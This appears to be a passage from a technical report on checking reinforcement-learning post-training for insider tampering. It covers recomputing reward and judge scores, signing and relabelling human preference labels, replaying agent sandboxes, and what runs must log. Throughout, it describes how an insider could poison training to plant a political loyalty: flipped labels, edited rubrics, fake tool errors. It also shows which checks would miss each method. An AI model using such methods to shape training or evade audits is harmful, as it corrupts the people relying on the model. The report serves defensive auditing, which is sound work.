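In the earlier example, changing one score from 0 to 1 altered all four advantages in the group. A change that large is easy to spot when the re-runners compare their scores with the log. But reward models usually produce decimals, and a much smaller change to a decimal score can affect the advantages just as much. Suppose the scores are 0.70, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.70, which give advantages of 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Adding 0.02 to the first score changes the advantages to +1.34, +0.45, −1.34 and −0.45, so a rollout that had no effect on the model becomes the one that training reinforces most. This happens because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny when the scores are close together. A re-runner who accepted any score within 0.02 of the log would miss the change. Re-runners should therefore recompute the advantages as well as the scores.

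### Which scores are easy to recompute

The table lists the usual sources of scores, starting with the easiest to recompute. The language-model judge appears twice because how easily its scores can be recomputed depends heavily on whose computers it runs on.

| Source of the score | What the re-runners run again | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer checker | A short program that compares the final answer with a stored one | Identical scores |
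| Unit tests | The logged code, in a copy of the original software environment | Identical scores, except where a test depends on timing |
| Trained reward model that outputs a number | One pass of the model over the prompt and answer | Identical scores if the batches match, otherwise tiny differences |
| Language-model judge with a written rubric, on the developer's own computers | The judge's written assessment, from its seed | As reproducible as a rollout |
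| The same kind of judge, hosted by another company | A request to that company | Similar scores, for as long as the model is available |

A program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run, which is one reason *What Broke & Why* advises developers to choose tasks that a program can check. Even large numbers of such scores are practical to repeat. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) estimates that one training run made 199,662 calls to Dafny, a tool that checks whether code provably meets its specification. Unit tests need more preparation. In the software-engineering stage of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an NVIDIA model, every rollout started a container holding a software project, where the model worked as an agent until it produced a code change. Re-runners who only want to check the score can apply the logged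 change to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests, without repeating the agent's work.

Some reward models reason in writing before they give a score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses one that describes the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each and ranks them. It compares every pair of rollouts for a prompt, so eight rollouts require 28 comparisons, and each rollout's score depends on the other seven. Re-runners therefore need the whole group, including any rollouts that the trainers later dropped.

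A rubric splits the judgment into separate criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a common rule for combining them:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that the answer meets) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a medical rubric gives +5 for advising an urgent visit to a doctor, +3 for explaining the warning signs, and −4 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. The maximum is 8 points, so an answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the judge overlooks the drug, the score is 5/8, or 0.625. The log should contain the judge's verdict on every criterion so that re-runners can see which verdict changed.

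*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training tolerates errors in these verdicts, but it looked at how well the trained models performed and did not establish which errors lead to which outcomes. Checking the verdicts still matters because errors that all favour one politician could teach a model loyalty to that politician without making its medical answers worse.

The scores that are easiest to recompute are probably the least useful to an insider. A model would learn a political loyalty most naturally from open-ended conversations, which no program can score. So the re-runners should expect to spend most of their effort on reward models, judges and the labels behind them.

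### Scoring one answer at a time

A reward model that outputs a number doesn't pick tokens at random, so it needs no seed, but rounding can still make its scores vary with the batch. vLLM's scoring interface isn't batch-invariant, so verl's full-determinism mode sends the reward model one request at a time, which makes the chip add the numbers in the same order every time. This leaves much of the GPU idle, and Hu and colleagues warn that it severely reduces throughput.

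Re-runners can't avoid this loss by scoring answers one at a time only during the check, because the original scores would still contain rounding from their original batches. A better solution would be batch-invariant kernels for the scoring interface, like those that already exist for generating text. Until these exist, the original trainers could round each score to two decimal places before using it, which would remove most of these small differences. If the differences were around 0.0001, about 1 score in 100 would be close enough to a boundary to round the other way, and the re-runners could look at those individually.

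### When somebody else hosts the judge

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge whether each answer met the criteria. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, about six months after the paper appeared and three months after giving notice. Nobody will then be able to repeat the scores through OpenAI's ordinary service. Naming an exact version in the request doesn't help, because the dated version shuts down on the same day. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released Anthropic model is retired, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, but customers can't use them. The requests themselves may also need changing, because the version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature.

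A judge may also change while it is still available. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 hosted models grade 2,377 school essays at least three times each. In all five pairs of older and newer models, the average score differed between the two, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One judge became unavailable halfway through the study. The service offered no way to set a random seed, and the model behind some names could change without notice.

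New versions of a judge change the order of answers as well as how harshly they are scored. If a new judge were harsher by the same amount on every answer, the advantages would stay the same, because the formula subtracts the group's mean. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to three openly available judges and to their successors. When they picked the top 30% by the new scores instead of the old ones, between 37% and 59% of the selection changed. Converting the old scores to the new scale with a formula removed less than 8% of the disagreement over individual proposals. One of the new judges gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different and sensible assessment of each. If a judge did that in reinforcement learning, and its scores were independent, more than half of all groups of eight rollouts would be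 tied, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found little evidence that newer judges are more accurate, so a re-runner can't assume that a disagreement with a newer judge points to a mistake in the original scores. They compared several sizes of one judge and several releases of another, and only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust improvement.

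Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated an unannounced policy change by keeping the same judge and scale but telling the judge to save the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The hosted judge's content filter also blocked scoring for a few of the answers, so the researchers filled in those scores by another rule. An insider who can edit the scoring prompt or the rubric can change the results without altering the reward model or editing the scores directly. Recomputing the scores from archived copies of the prompt and rubric would expose a temporary edit, but not a rubric that was malicious from the start.

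The original trainers should therefore freeze and record a hash of everything that affects a score: the judge's weights, the software that runs it, the prompt, the rubric, the sampling settings, the code that turns the judge's text into a number, and the rule for answers the judge fails to score. Zhang and Yang could do this for the weights because their judges were open models they could download. A frontier developer that uses its own models as judges can do the same if it keeps the old versions.

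A developer that has to use another company's judge can check whether the judge has changed. Sunkavalli had every judge re-grade the same 12 essays at several points in the study. He calculated that re-grading 20 essays would have revealed four of the five version changes, and that the smallest would have needed about 100. Re-runners can begin by having the judge re-grade a fixed set of answers that it scored during training. If those scores have changed, a mismatch on other answers is poor evidence of tampering. The judge's company could also sign each score it returns, which would stop an insider from editing the score later, even if nobody could compute it again.

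### Proving a score to an outsider

An outside body that checks a developer's work may not be allowed to see the reward model. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check scores without seeing it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the reward model's weights. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. For each score, the developer then produces a cryptographic proof that a reward model with those weights computed it. The checker can verify the proof without the weights and without repeating the computation.

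The proof also has to belong to the right answer. Otherwise, an insider could take a genuine proof of a high score and attach it to an answer that deserved a low one. VRMaaS ties each proof to an identifier for the request, which includes hashes of the prompt and response and a single-use number. It also ties the proof to the weights, the numerical settings, the version of the checking program and the order of the computation's steps. For comparison, Liao and colleagues built a simpler system that proved only the computation. It accepted proofs after six kinds of substitution, such as swapping the request or the model, all of which the VRMaaS checks rejected.

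Liao and colleagues tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU. Producing a complete proof took from 49.8 seconds (smallest model, 256 tokens of text) to 206.1 seconds (largest model, 512 tokens). Checking a proof took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. At those speeds, a GPU would need 14 to 57 hours to prove 1,000 scores, and a checker could verify them in about an hour. Proving as many scores as the Dafny run used would take one GPU four to sixteen months, and frontier runs are far larger. They recommend the system for delayed audits.

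A random sample of 1,000 proofs would almost certainly expose a developer that had replaced the reward model for 1% of its scores. But if an insider had altered 1 score in 10,000, the sample would have less than a 10% chance of including an altered score. Re-runners inside the company, who can use the reward model directly, should score every answer again, because scoring an answer takes a small fraction of the time that proving its score does.

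Three limitations of VRMaaS matter for a tampering check. First, it uses whole-number arithmetic to make the proof practical, so its scores differ from the ordinary ones. The average difference ranged from 0.09 to 2.33, and the ranking reversed for between 1% and 6.5% of pairs of answers. Because small score differences can strongly affect advantages, the developer would have to train on the whole-number scores for the proofs to be strong evidence about the training. Second, the proof begins after the software has turned the text into numbers. It doesn't show that those numbers came from the logged answer, so an insider could still substitute the numbers from a better answer. Third, VRMaaS covers only reward models that produce a score in one pass. NVIDIA's reward models write out their reasoning first and were built from a model with 235 billion parameters, so proving one of their scores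 would take vastly more computation.

### Repeating the reward model's own training

Since recomputing scores can't expose a corrupted reward model, the next step is to repeat the reward model's training.

In the classic method, the model learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred *a* to *b*. If R is the score it gives an answer, the probability it assigns to that choice is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

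Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. Suppose the model already scores *a* one point higher than *b*, which gives a 73% probability that *a* is chosen. A correct label, favoring *a*, pushes the scores apart with a strength of 1 − 0.73, or 0.27. A flipped label pushes them together with a strength of 0.73, so it cancels more than two correct ones.

Replaying the training of a reward model on human preference labels is no harder than replaying supervised fine-tuning, because the labels are a fixed dataset. Newer reward models can take more work. NVIDIA trained the one for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) with reinforcement learning, in batches of 128 prompts with eight generated assessments each. This training produces its own rollouts, which need the same logging and checks as the main model's. Scores are easier to check if the reward model then stays fixed. *Each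 Prompt Matters* (2025) froze its reward model before the main reinforcement learning began, so a single hash could identify the model behind all of the scores.

These checks are worth doing because the labels can affect so much of post-training. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* with a reward model throughout its multi-task reinforcement learning, and again in a separate final stage. Some of the reward model's data was public, but some consisted of human preferences that NVIDIA had collected more recently. Private labels like these are easier for an insider to target because nobody outside has a copy to compare them with.

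### How often people give the same answer twice

Re-running the training shows that the reward model came from the recorded labels, but not that people really gave those labels. Asking the same people again is not conclusive either.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices where they had first called one answer much better, but only 59% of those where they had called it slightly better.

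*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeated ratings in two existing datasets. One person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, though it consisted only of the user saying hello and the model offering to help. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor. These cases are extreme, but in one of the datasets the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the near-identical items they rated.

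Different people disagree about as often. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Researchers often give a figure called kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

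If two people choosing at random would agree half the time, 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.428, the value the paper reports. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation (about 75% agreement by the same formula) but 0.348 for the arts (about 67%).

Agreement between human evaluators can vary widely. Three evaluators in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared answers from models trained on different alignment data, and their kappa was only 0.142. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators judged whether an answer broke one particular rule, and pairs of them agreed in 88.9% of cases. *EUDAIMONIA*'s more specific question probably explains much of the difference.

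A single label that changes when annotators repeat the comparison is not evidence of tampering. There is little reason to go back to the original annotators, because they may match their own earlier labels no more often than other annotators would, and an insider could have bribed them.

### Signing the labels

Re-runners can still confirm that a label is the one the annotator gave. Each annotator has a secret key, which their software uses to digitally sign every label. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and any later change to the label makes the signature invalid.

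The signed record of each label should contain the annotator's choice, hashes of the prompt and both answers in the order the annotator saw them, the date, and the version of the instructions. If the signature covered only the words "the first answer is better", an insider could move it to another pair or swap the two answers. Each record should also have a running number, so that a deleted label leaves a gap.

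Deletions need this attention because developers have good reasons to discard labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments, mostly because people had failed attention checks or behaved oddly. Such rules can change the result even if every remaining label is genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. An insider who wanted a more permissive model could therefore argue for a filter that removes stricter annotators. The re-runners need the discarded labels and should apply the written exclusion rules themselves.

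Signatures don't help if the insider controls the keys. An insider who can register new annotators can invent some and sign labels in their names. The company that employs the annotators should therefore issue the keys, and the re-runners can compare the registered annotators with its payment records. These checks won't catch a bribed annotator, whose signature is still valid, or a dishonest labelling company. To detect either, the re-runners need a second opinion on the pairs.

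### Relabelling a sample

For that second opinion, new annotators compare some of the same pairs under the same instructions, without seeing the original labels. No single disagreement means much, but flipped labels lower the total number of agreements. If *p* is the normal rate of agreement and somebody has flipped a fraction *f* of the labels, the expected number of agreements among *n* pairs is

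n × [p − f(2p − 1)]

Suppose people normally agree 75% of the time and the re-runners relabel 1,000 pairs. They should expect 750 agreements if nobody has tampered with the labels. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 13.7, so about 95% of samples of untampered labels will fall within two standard deviations, between 723 and 777. If an insider has flipped 2% of the labels, the expected number falls to 740, which is well within that range, so the re-runners wouldn't notice. They would have to relabel 7,500 pairs before the expected shortfall equalled two standard deviations, and even then they would detect it only about half the time.

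An insider with a particular aim, however, would concentrate the flipped labels on pairs relevant to that aim. Suppose 200 pairs concern one politician, and in each pair one answer is more favourable to him. Honest annotators prefer the favourable answer in half the pairs. The insider flips the labels on the other half, so all 200 now favour the politician. When new annotators relabel these pairs, they should agree with the log about 100 times, compared with 150 without tampering. The standard deviation is 6, so a shortfall of 50 is far too large to be chance.

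The direction of the disagreements is even clearer evidence of the insider's tampering. If the labels were honest, the new annotators would disagree with about 50 of the 200, and they would be more favourable to the politician in about half of those cases. If the labels had been tampered with, the new annotators would disagree with about 100 and be less favourable in every case. Even ten disagreements in a row in the same direction would be suspicious. But someone has to think of sorting the pairs by politician to see this pattern. A milder imbalance can also have an innocent cause, since one group of annotators may read the instructions differently from another.

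The test depends heavily on how often people normally agree. When chance agreement is 50%, the factor 2p − 1 in the formula equals kappa, so flipped labels are much harder to detect at a kappa of 0.142 than at 0.5. With 200 pairs and a kappa of 0.142, flipping half of the labels would lower agreement by only about two standard deviations. The normal rate also has to come from the same topic. Experts agreed on 67% of pairs about the arts, so 200 honest pairs on that topic would give about 135 agreements, and a re-runner who expected 150 would wrongly suspect tampering. The simplest way to get the right rate is for the labelling company to have a second person label some pairs on every topic during the original collection, and to seal those results with the rest.

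These numbers strongly favor sampling by topic. Suppose the developer has 50,000 labelled pairs on 100 topics and can relabel only 5,000. A random 5,000 would include about 20 of the 200 pairs about the politician. The flipped labels among them would lower the overall total by about 5 agreements, while chance can easily move it by 60. If the re-runners instead take 50 pairs from each topic, they should expect about 37 agreements per topic when the labels are honest and 25 where an insider has flipped half. Investigating every topic with 28 or fewer agreements would catch the tampered topic 87% of the time and raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 400 honest topics.

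Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to collecting human preference labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid people $14 an hour for a half-hour task that yielded about nine usable judgments per person. At that rate, 5,000 labels would cost less than $4,000 in pay, though experts in law or medicine would charge much more.

The re-runners should sort the pairs into topics themselves, because an insider who did the sorting could scatter the flipped pairs under harmless headings. They should make the most sensitive topics narrow, because pairs about one politician would hardly affect the total for a topic as broad as "politics". For small topics that an insider might care about, such as individual politicians, governments and the developer's own executives, the re-runners should relabel every pair.

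## Checking tool calls and other environment responses

The checks described so far mostly assume that the model writes one answer to one prompt. An agent acts over many turns, and its environment may be a code sandbox, a browser, a search engine, or another model simulating a user. The agent continues from each of the environment's responses, so a one-line difference in a response can change everything that follows. Agent training is therefore the hardest part of post-training to repeat.

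Tool calls and other environment responses are also a large part of post-training. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform that runs DeepSeek's sandboxes. One unit of about 160 machines serves around 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. Half of the sampled containers ran for more than 17 minutes, and 1% ran for more than three hours.

An insider could use the environment to steer training. Suppose the search tool returns an error whenever an agent looks for criticism of one politician. Agents that keep trying run out of turns and score 0, while agents that give up and write a favourable summary score 1, so the model learns not to look for criticism. Re-runners would miss this if they checked only that the model wrote its tokens and the scorer gave the scores, so they also need to check what the environment returned.

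### Why the same command gives different results

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by agents to fix bugs in real software. The success rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Some of this variation comes from the model, but the environment also adds several kinds.

| Source of variation | Example |
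|---|---|
| Random seeds | A login service issues a different token each time |
| Clocks and timeouts | A command finishes just before its time limit in one run and just after it in another |
| Process scheduling | Two programs running at once print their lines in a different order |
| Network content | A news page changes overnight |
| Changing services | A package index offers a newer version of a library |
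| Other models | A simulated user words the same request differently |

Timeouts depend on how busy the machine is. Huang and colleagues found that unrelated work on the same processor core slowed time-sensitive tasks by 45.2%, and by 17.3% after they changed how the machines share out work. A test suite that takes 50 seconds on a quiet machine would take about 73 seconds with the first slowdown and 59 with the second. With a 60-second limit, an agent would see a timeout in the first case and the test results in the second. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran the same benchmark with six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the largest and smallest allocations.

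Live websites are worse, because many vary on purpose. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists A/B tests, personalisation, rate limits and systems that block bots. Some developers also add faults deliberately so that agents learn to cope with them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with tools that sometimes failed, gave inconsistent answers or returned partial results. Re-runners can reproduce such faults if the software draws each one from a random stream tied to that call, as *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) does. If all calls share one stream, which call gets which fault depends on the order in which the calls arrive.

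Even a perfectly stable sandbox can give different results for the same command at different times. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prints a file, edits it and prints it again. To check one command, re-runners therefore have to repeat everything that came before it or restore a saved copy of the sandbox.

### Why seeds are not enough

verl's full-determinism mode does not make rollouts with tools repeat bit for bit, and Hu and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that verl gives each tool-using rollout a random identifier and no fixed priority, so a request may go to a different copy of the model on the next run. Programmers could fix this. The second is that tools take a different amount of time on each run, which changes the order in which requests reach the sampling server. Hu and colleagues regard this as inherent to multi-turn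 agents, and setting a seed for every request doesn't prevent it.

If the server is batch-invariant and each seed depends only on the training step, the rollout and the turn, the same conversation should give the same next tokens regardless of the order in which requests arrive. Timing would still affect which weights produce a rollout and which update uses it. Re-runners can't recreate that timing by running everything again, so they should take it from the log and check each rollout separately.

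### Three remedies

| Remedy | What re-runners can check | What they can't check | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record every response and feed it back | The weight updates, and whether the model wrote the logged commands | Whether the environment really gave those responses | Storage, and protecting private data |
| Save the environment and repeat the commands | Whether the environment gave those responses | Responses from outside the saved environment | Storing the environments and running the commands |
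| Replace live services with frozen copies | Searches and page visits, including new ones in a fresh re-run | Whether somebody tampered with the copy before training | Building the copies, and training on a less realistic web |

A developer will probably need all three methods. Recordings cover every rollout, repeating commands tests a sample of the recordings, and frozen copies extend that test to searches. The evidence for these methods comes from debugging and evaluating agents, where nobody was trying to hide anything.

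### Recording the responses

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) states the principle of recording every input that can vary and running the deterministic parts again. If the log includes the environment's responses, re-runners can replay the weight updates as they would for single-turn rollouts. They can also run the model over the whole conversation to test whether it wrote the logged commands.

DeepSeek built such a record so that it could resume interrupted rollouts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes an ordered log of every command and its result in each sandbox. When a higher-priority job interrupted training, the software resumed a rollout by reusing the logged results. Repeating the commands could have done damage, since a command that adds a line to a file would add it twice. From V4.1 onwards, rollouts run on machines that such jobs cannot claim, and Huang and colleagues say that recovery no longer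 needs the log. A developer with this newer design should still keep the log for checking.

The replay software should stop at the first discrepancy. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a replay ends if a request is missing, out of order or different from the recorded one. If the software skipped a missing request and continued, it would hide the kind of edit that re-runners are looking for.

Recordings can contain passwords and personal details, which the software in *Chronicle* (2026) removes before it writes anything to the log. A replay, however, needs the exact text that the model read. If even one password were replaced with a placeholder, the weights would no longer match. The original trainers should either remove such details before the model sees them or keep the full responses in encrypted form.

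Recordings are also little use for a fresh re-run, because new rollouts would soon contain a command that nobody ran in the original training. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses isn't enough if the agent asks different questions.

The main weakness of a recording is that it does not show where a response came from. If an insider's false error message is in the log, the weights from the re-run will still match the original weights.

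### Running the commands again

Re-runners can check whether a sandbox really gave a response by starting a fresh copy of it and repeating the logged commands. This saves most of the rollout time because the model doesn't have to write anything. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues measured three kinds of agent training and found that tools took 7% to 43% of the average rollout's time. Repeating the commands mostly uses CPUs instead of GPUs.

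Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, provide the best evidence on how often this works for coding agents. To find the step at which an agent's attempt to fix a bug went wrong, they had to reconstruct what the agent had seen. They started a new container without network access and ran the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared the output, the return code (a number that shows whether a command succeeded) and the changed files with the record. Before comparing outputs, they applied 26 rules to mask timestamps, durations, temporary paths and similar values.

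Of 94 rollouts, 70 (74%) matched from beginning to end. Of the 24 that failed, 22 first differed in the printed output, typically in a random token or the order of a list, and only one first differed in the files. A second, weaker agent had almost the same match rate, 72%. So about a quarter of honest rollouts would fail a strict comparison, but mostly for reasons a person could recognise by reading the two outputs.

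Re-runners should use the looser comparisons carefully. Shen and colleagues accepted some outputs if they matched after their lines were sorted, and others if they contained the same characters in any order. That is reasonable for debugging, but "12 passed, 3 failed" and "3 passed, 12 failed" contain the same characters, so re-runners should never ignore character order in test results.

The match rate depends heavily on when the random seed is set. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, repeated 71 failed rollouts in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. When they set the seed once at the start, 42 rollouts matched in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset it before every step, 68 did. Most of the additional matches had previously differed only in the printed expiry times of login tokens. When only database changes and test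 results were compared, 66 rollouts matched with the seed set once and 70 with it reset before every step.

Hidden differences can remain even when everything compared matches. Liu and Lu reconstructed one rollout in two ways, and the outputs, databases and test results all agreed, but the two random-number generators were at different positions. When they then sent the same password-reset request to both reconstructions, the printed responses were identical but the stored data differed. A later command that read the reset code would have given different results. Re-runners should treat a match as evidence only about the steps they have repeated, so they should keep comparing to the end of the rollout.

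For long rollouts, re-runners may want to start partway through from a snapshot, a saved copy of the sandbox's state. The snapshot has to include running programs as well as files. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that restoring one without the other can leave the two inconsistent. In their measurements, an existing system, E2B, took about 1.1 seconds to save a snapshot and 0.4 seconds to restore one, while DeltaBox takes 11 and 2 milliseconds. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues save a snapshot only when repeating a command would take longer than saving and restoring the result, which is a sensible rule for re-runners too.

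A snapshot can also be incomplete or false. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) tested snapshots by restoring five copies of each and comparing their hashes, which matched in all 144 tests. But this test can't detect what a snapshot left out, because all five copies lack it. An insider could also alter a sandbox before saving it. The re-runners should therefore recreate at least some snapshots by starting from the original image, the file that contains the sandbox's initial software, and repeating the commands.

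The image itself needs checking for the same reason. *Auditability Is Not One Property* notes that repeating recorded steps verifies the record but cannot show that whoever made it was honest. If the insider built the false error message into the image, repeating the command will return the same message. For open-source projects, re-runners can build some of the images themselves from the public code.

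Storage is likely to be the largest cost. The container and virtual-machine images that DeepSeek used in one week took up more than 130 terabytes, according to Huang and colleagues. A developer has to keep these files for as long as it might want to repeat the commands. TVCACHE reduces the work of running commands by storing the result of a sequence and reusing it when another rollout starts with the same sequence, which happened for up to 70% of calls. An insider who altered one stored result could affect many rollouts, but the re-runners would need to repeat that sequence only once to check it for all of them.

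Repeating commands is unsafe when they change something outside the sandbox. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planarian* that restoring a sandbox does not undo changes to remote services. Their system records an undo action for each remote change, such as restoring the old values in a database. This added 1% to 3% to the completion time in administration tasks, but somebody has to write the undo actions for each service. Nobody can unsend an email, so training environments should use a simulated mail server, and anyone re-running the training should switch the network off.

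### Freezing the services

Re-runners learn little from repeating a web search a month later, because honest results will have changed. The original trainers can avoid this problem by giving agents a frozen copy of the web from the start. *RAVine* (2025) uses a fixed collection of about 11 million documents with its own search tools, and *UniACE* (2026) combines saved pages with a local search engine. Because the copy doesn't change, the trainers can publish its hash and the re-runners can search it for tampering.

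Public archives are a poor substitute. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that the Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of websites, returns errors for pages it never saved and limits how quickly users can request saved ones.

The re-run needs a frozen copy of the search engine as well as the pages. The web tools in *OWE-Bench* (2026) hide everything published after a chosen date. In testing, they returned none of 1,100 items published after that date, and an audit of 600 search sessions found new or undatable content in only four. But they couldn't restore the old ranking, so papers and software that became prominent later appeared slightly higher than they would have on that date. An agent usually opens the first few results, so a small change in ranking can change the whole rollout.

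With both frozen, results repeat almost perfectly. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) repeated 147 read-only calls on a fixed collection of web text. Of these, 144 returned the same rows, though five of those returned them in a different order. In the other three, several items tied for the last place in the list, and the database could return any of them. A fixed rule for breaking ties would have prevented this.

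Simulated users can be frozen too, if the developer runs the model that plays them. The developer should save that model's weights, prompts and seeds so that the re-runners can check the simulated users' messages in the same way as the agent's.

Some training will still use live services, and the best available evidence of what they returned is a second recording made by people outside the training team. DeepSeek's platform has a convenient place to make one, because all requests from the training machines to the sandboxes pass through a single gateway. If a separate team ran the gateway and kept its own log, nobody on the training team could alter a response afterwards without creating a mismatch between the two recordings. A similar gateway between the tools and the internet would record what websites returned.

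### One coding episode from start to finish

Suppose an agent has to fix a leap-year bug in an open-source calendar library. The log contains four commands and a reward of 1. The re-runners start a container from the original image, with the same processor and memory limits and no network access, and run the four commands.

| Part of the episode | Must match exactly | May differ |
|---|---|---|
| Repository image | The image's hash | The machine it runs on |
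| Command 1: search the code for "leap" | The lines found | Their order, if the tool searches several files at once |
| Command 2: edit one file | The file's new contents and the return code | The time of the edit |
| Command 3: run 40 tests, of which 2 fail | Which tests fail, and why | Durations, temporary paths and memory addresses |
| Command 4: run all the tests, stopped after 60 seconds | The results of tests that finished in both runs | How far the tests got, and whether they reached the limit |
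| Reward: the scorer's tests pass | The final code, every test result and the reward | Durations |

If command 2 leaves different contents in the file, the re-runners can stop and investigate, because editing a file in an identical container is deterministic. If command 3 reports a third failing test, they should run the command several more times. The extra failure probably depends on timing if it appears only occasionally, but it contradicts the log if it appears every time.

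Command 4 is the hardest to judge. Suppose it finishes in 57 seconds in the re-run and every test passes. The original agent saw only a timeout and may have spent its next turn looking for an endless loop. The re-runners should leave the recorded timeout in the model's text, because that is what the model read. They should also accept the timeout as plausible, because 57 seconds is close enough to the limit that a busy machine could have pushed the command past it. If the command finished in 3 seconds, a busy machine would be a poor explanation for the timeout.

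A timeout can also affect later commands by leaving a half-written file. If the files differ after command 4, the re-runners can restore a snapshot from that point, if the original run saved one. Otherwise, they can still check the reward by scoring the logged code changes again. Shen and colleagues scored 46 sets of code changes a second time and got the same verdict on every one. Without tampering, rewards should therefore differ much less often than printed output.

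## What the original run must log

Most of the checks described so far work only if the original run recorded the right things. For example, nobody can recover a random seed that the software never saved. The original trainers should therefore log everything that the re-runners can't recompute. For the rest, a hash is often enough, because the re-runners can recompute the item and check that its hash matches.

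The table sorts the items into three tiers, and each tier also requires the items in the earlier ones. Tier 1 is enough to replay the weight updates. Tier 2 is enough to test whether the rollouts and scores are genuine. Tier 3 is enough to regenerate everything except the human labels.

| Item | Tier | Why the check fails without it | Can re-runners recompute it? | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
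| Hash of the base checkpoint | 1 | A different base could go unnoticed | Yes, but only the original hash reveals a swap | Software that saves the base |
| Code and container versions | 1 | Other kernels round differently | No | Build system |
| Hardware layout: GPU type and number, division of the model, communication pattern | 1 | The order of additions changes | No | Cluster scheduler |
| Configuration, and every change to it during the run | 1 | Updates use the wrong settings | No | Configuration service, with the name of whoever made the change |
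| Data order and batch layout | 1 | Examples enter the wrong update or add up in a different order | Yes, if a fixed rule and seed determine both | Data loader |
| Periodic training states, and a hash after every update | 1 | Every replay has to begin at the base | Yes, by replaying | Trainer, with a second hash from the storage service |
| Rollouts used in training: IDs of all tokens the model read or wrote, and their probabilities | 1 | The trainer has nothing to learn from | Only with tier 3 | Sampling servers |
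| Expert routing, if the trainer reused it | 1 | Updates change the wrong experts | Sometimes, with batch-invariant sampling | Sampling servers |
| Scores | 1 | The advantages are unknown | With tier 2 | Scoring service |
| Teacher models, if the run used distillation | 1 | The model has nothing to imitate | No | Storage service |
| Restarts, skipped updates and manual interventions | 1 | The replay makes updates that the original did not | No | Cluster scheduler, plus the engineer's reason |
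| Hash of the deployed weights | 1 | The replay could match a model that nobody uses | Yes, from the deployed file | Deployment system |
| Prompts, seeds and sampling settings | 2 | Nobody can test how the tokens were chosen | Seeds only, if a fixed rule sets them | Sampling servers |
| Weight version for every token | 2 | Honest rollouts fail against the wrong weights | Not reliably | Sampling servers |
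| Unused rollouts, with the reason | 2 | Biased selection goes unnoticed | Only with tier 3 | Sampling servers |
| Scorer version: weights, prompt, rubric and code | 2 | A false score looks like a changed scorer | No | Scoring service |
| Signed human labels | 2 | The reward model may have learned from invented judgments | No | Annotators |
| Second record of environment responses | 2 | An edited response looks genuine | Partly, with tier 3 | Gateway run by another team |
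| Sandbox images, snapshots, frozen web pages and simulated users | 3 | Repeated commands give different results | No | Sandbox platform |
| Sampling software and the values that fix its kernel choices | 3 | Rounding changes a token, and the texts diverge | No | Sampling servers |

A developer worried about insiders needs at least tier 2, because a replay alone wouldn't detect false rollouts and scores. To save storage in tier 3, the developer could keep all the sandbox images until the re-runners have picked which rollouts to regenerate, then delete the images those rollouts don't use.

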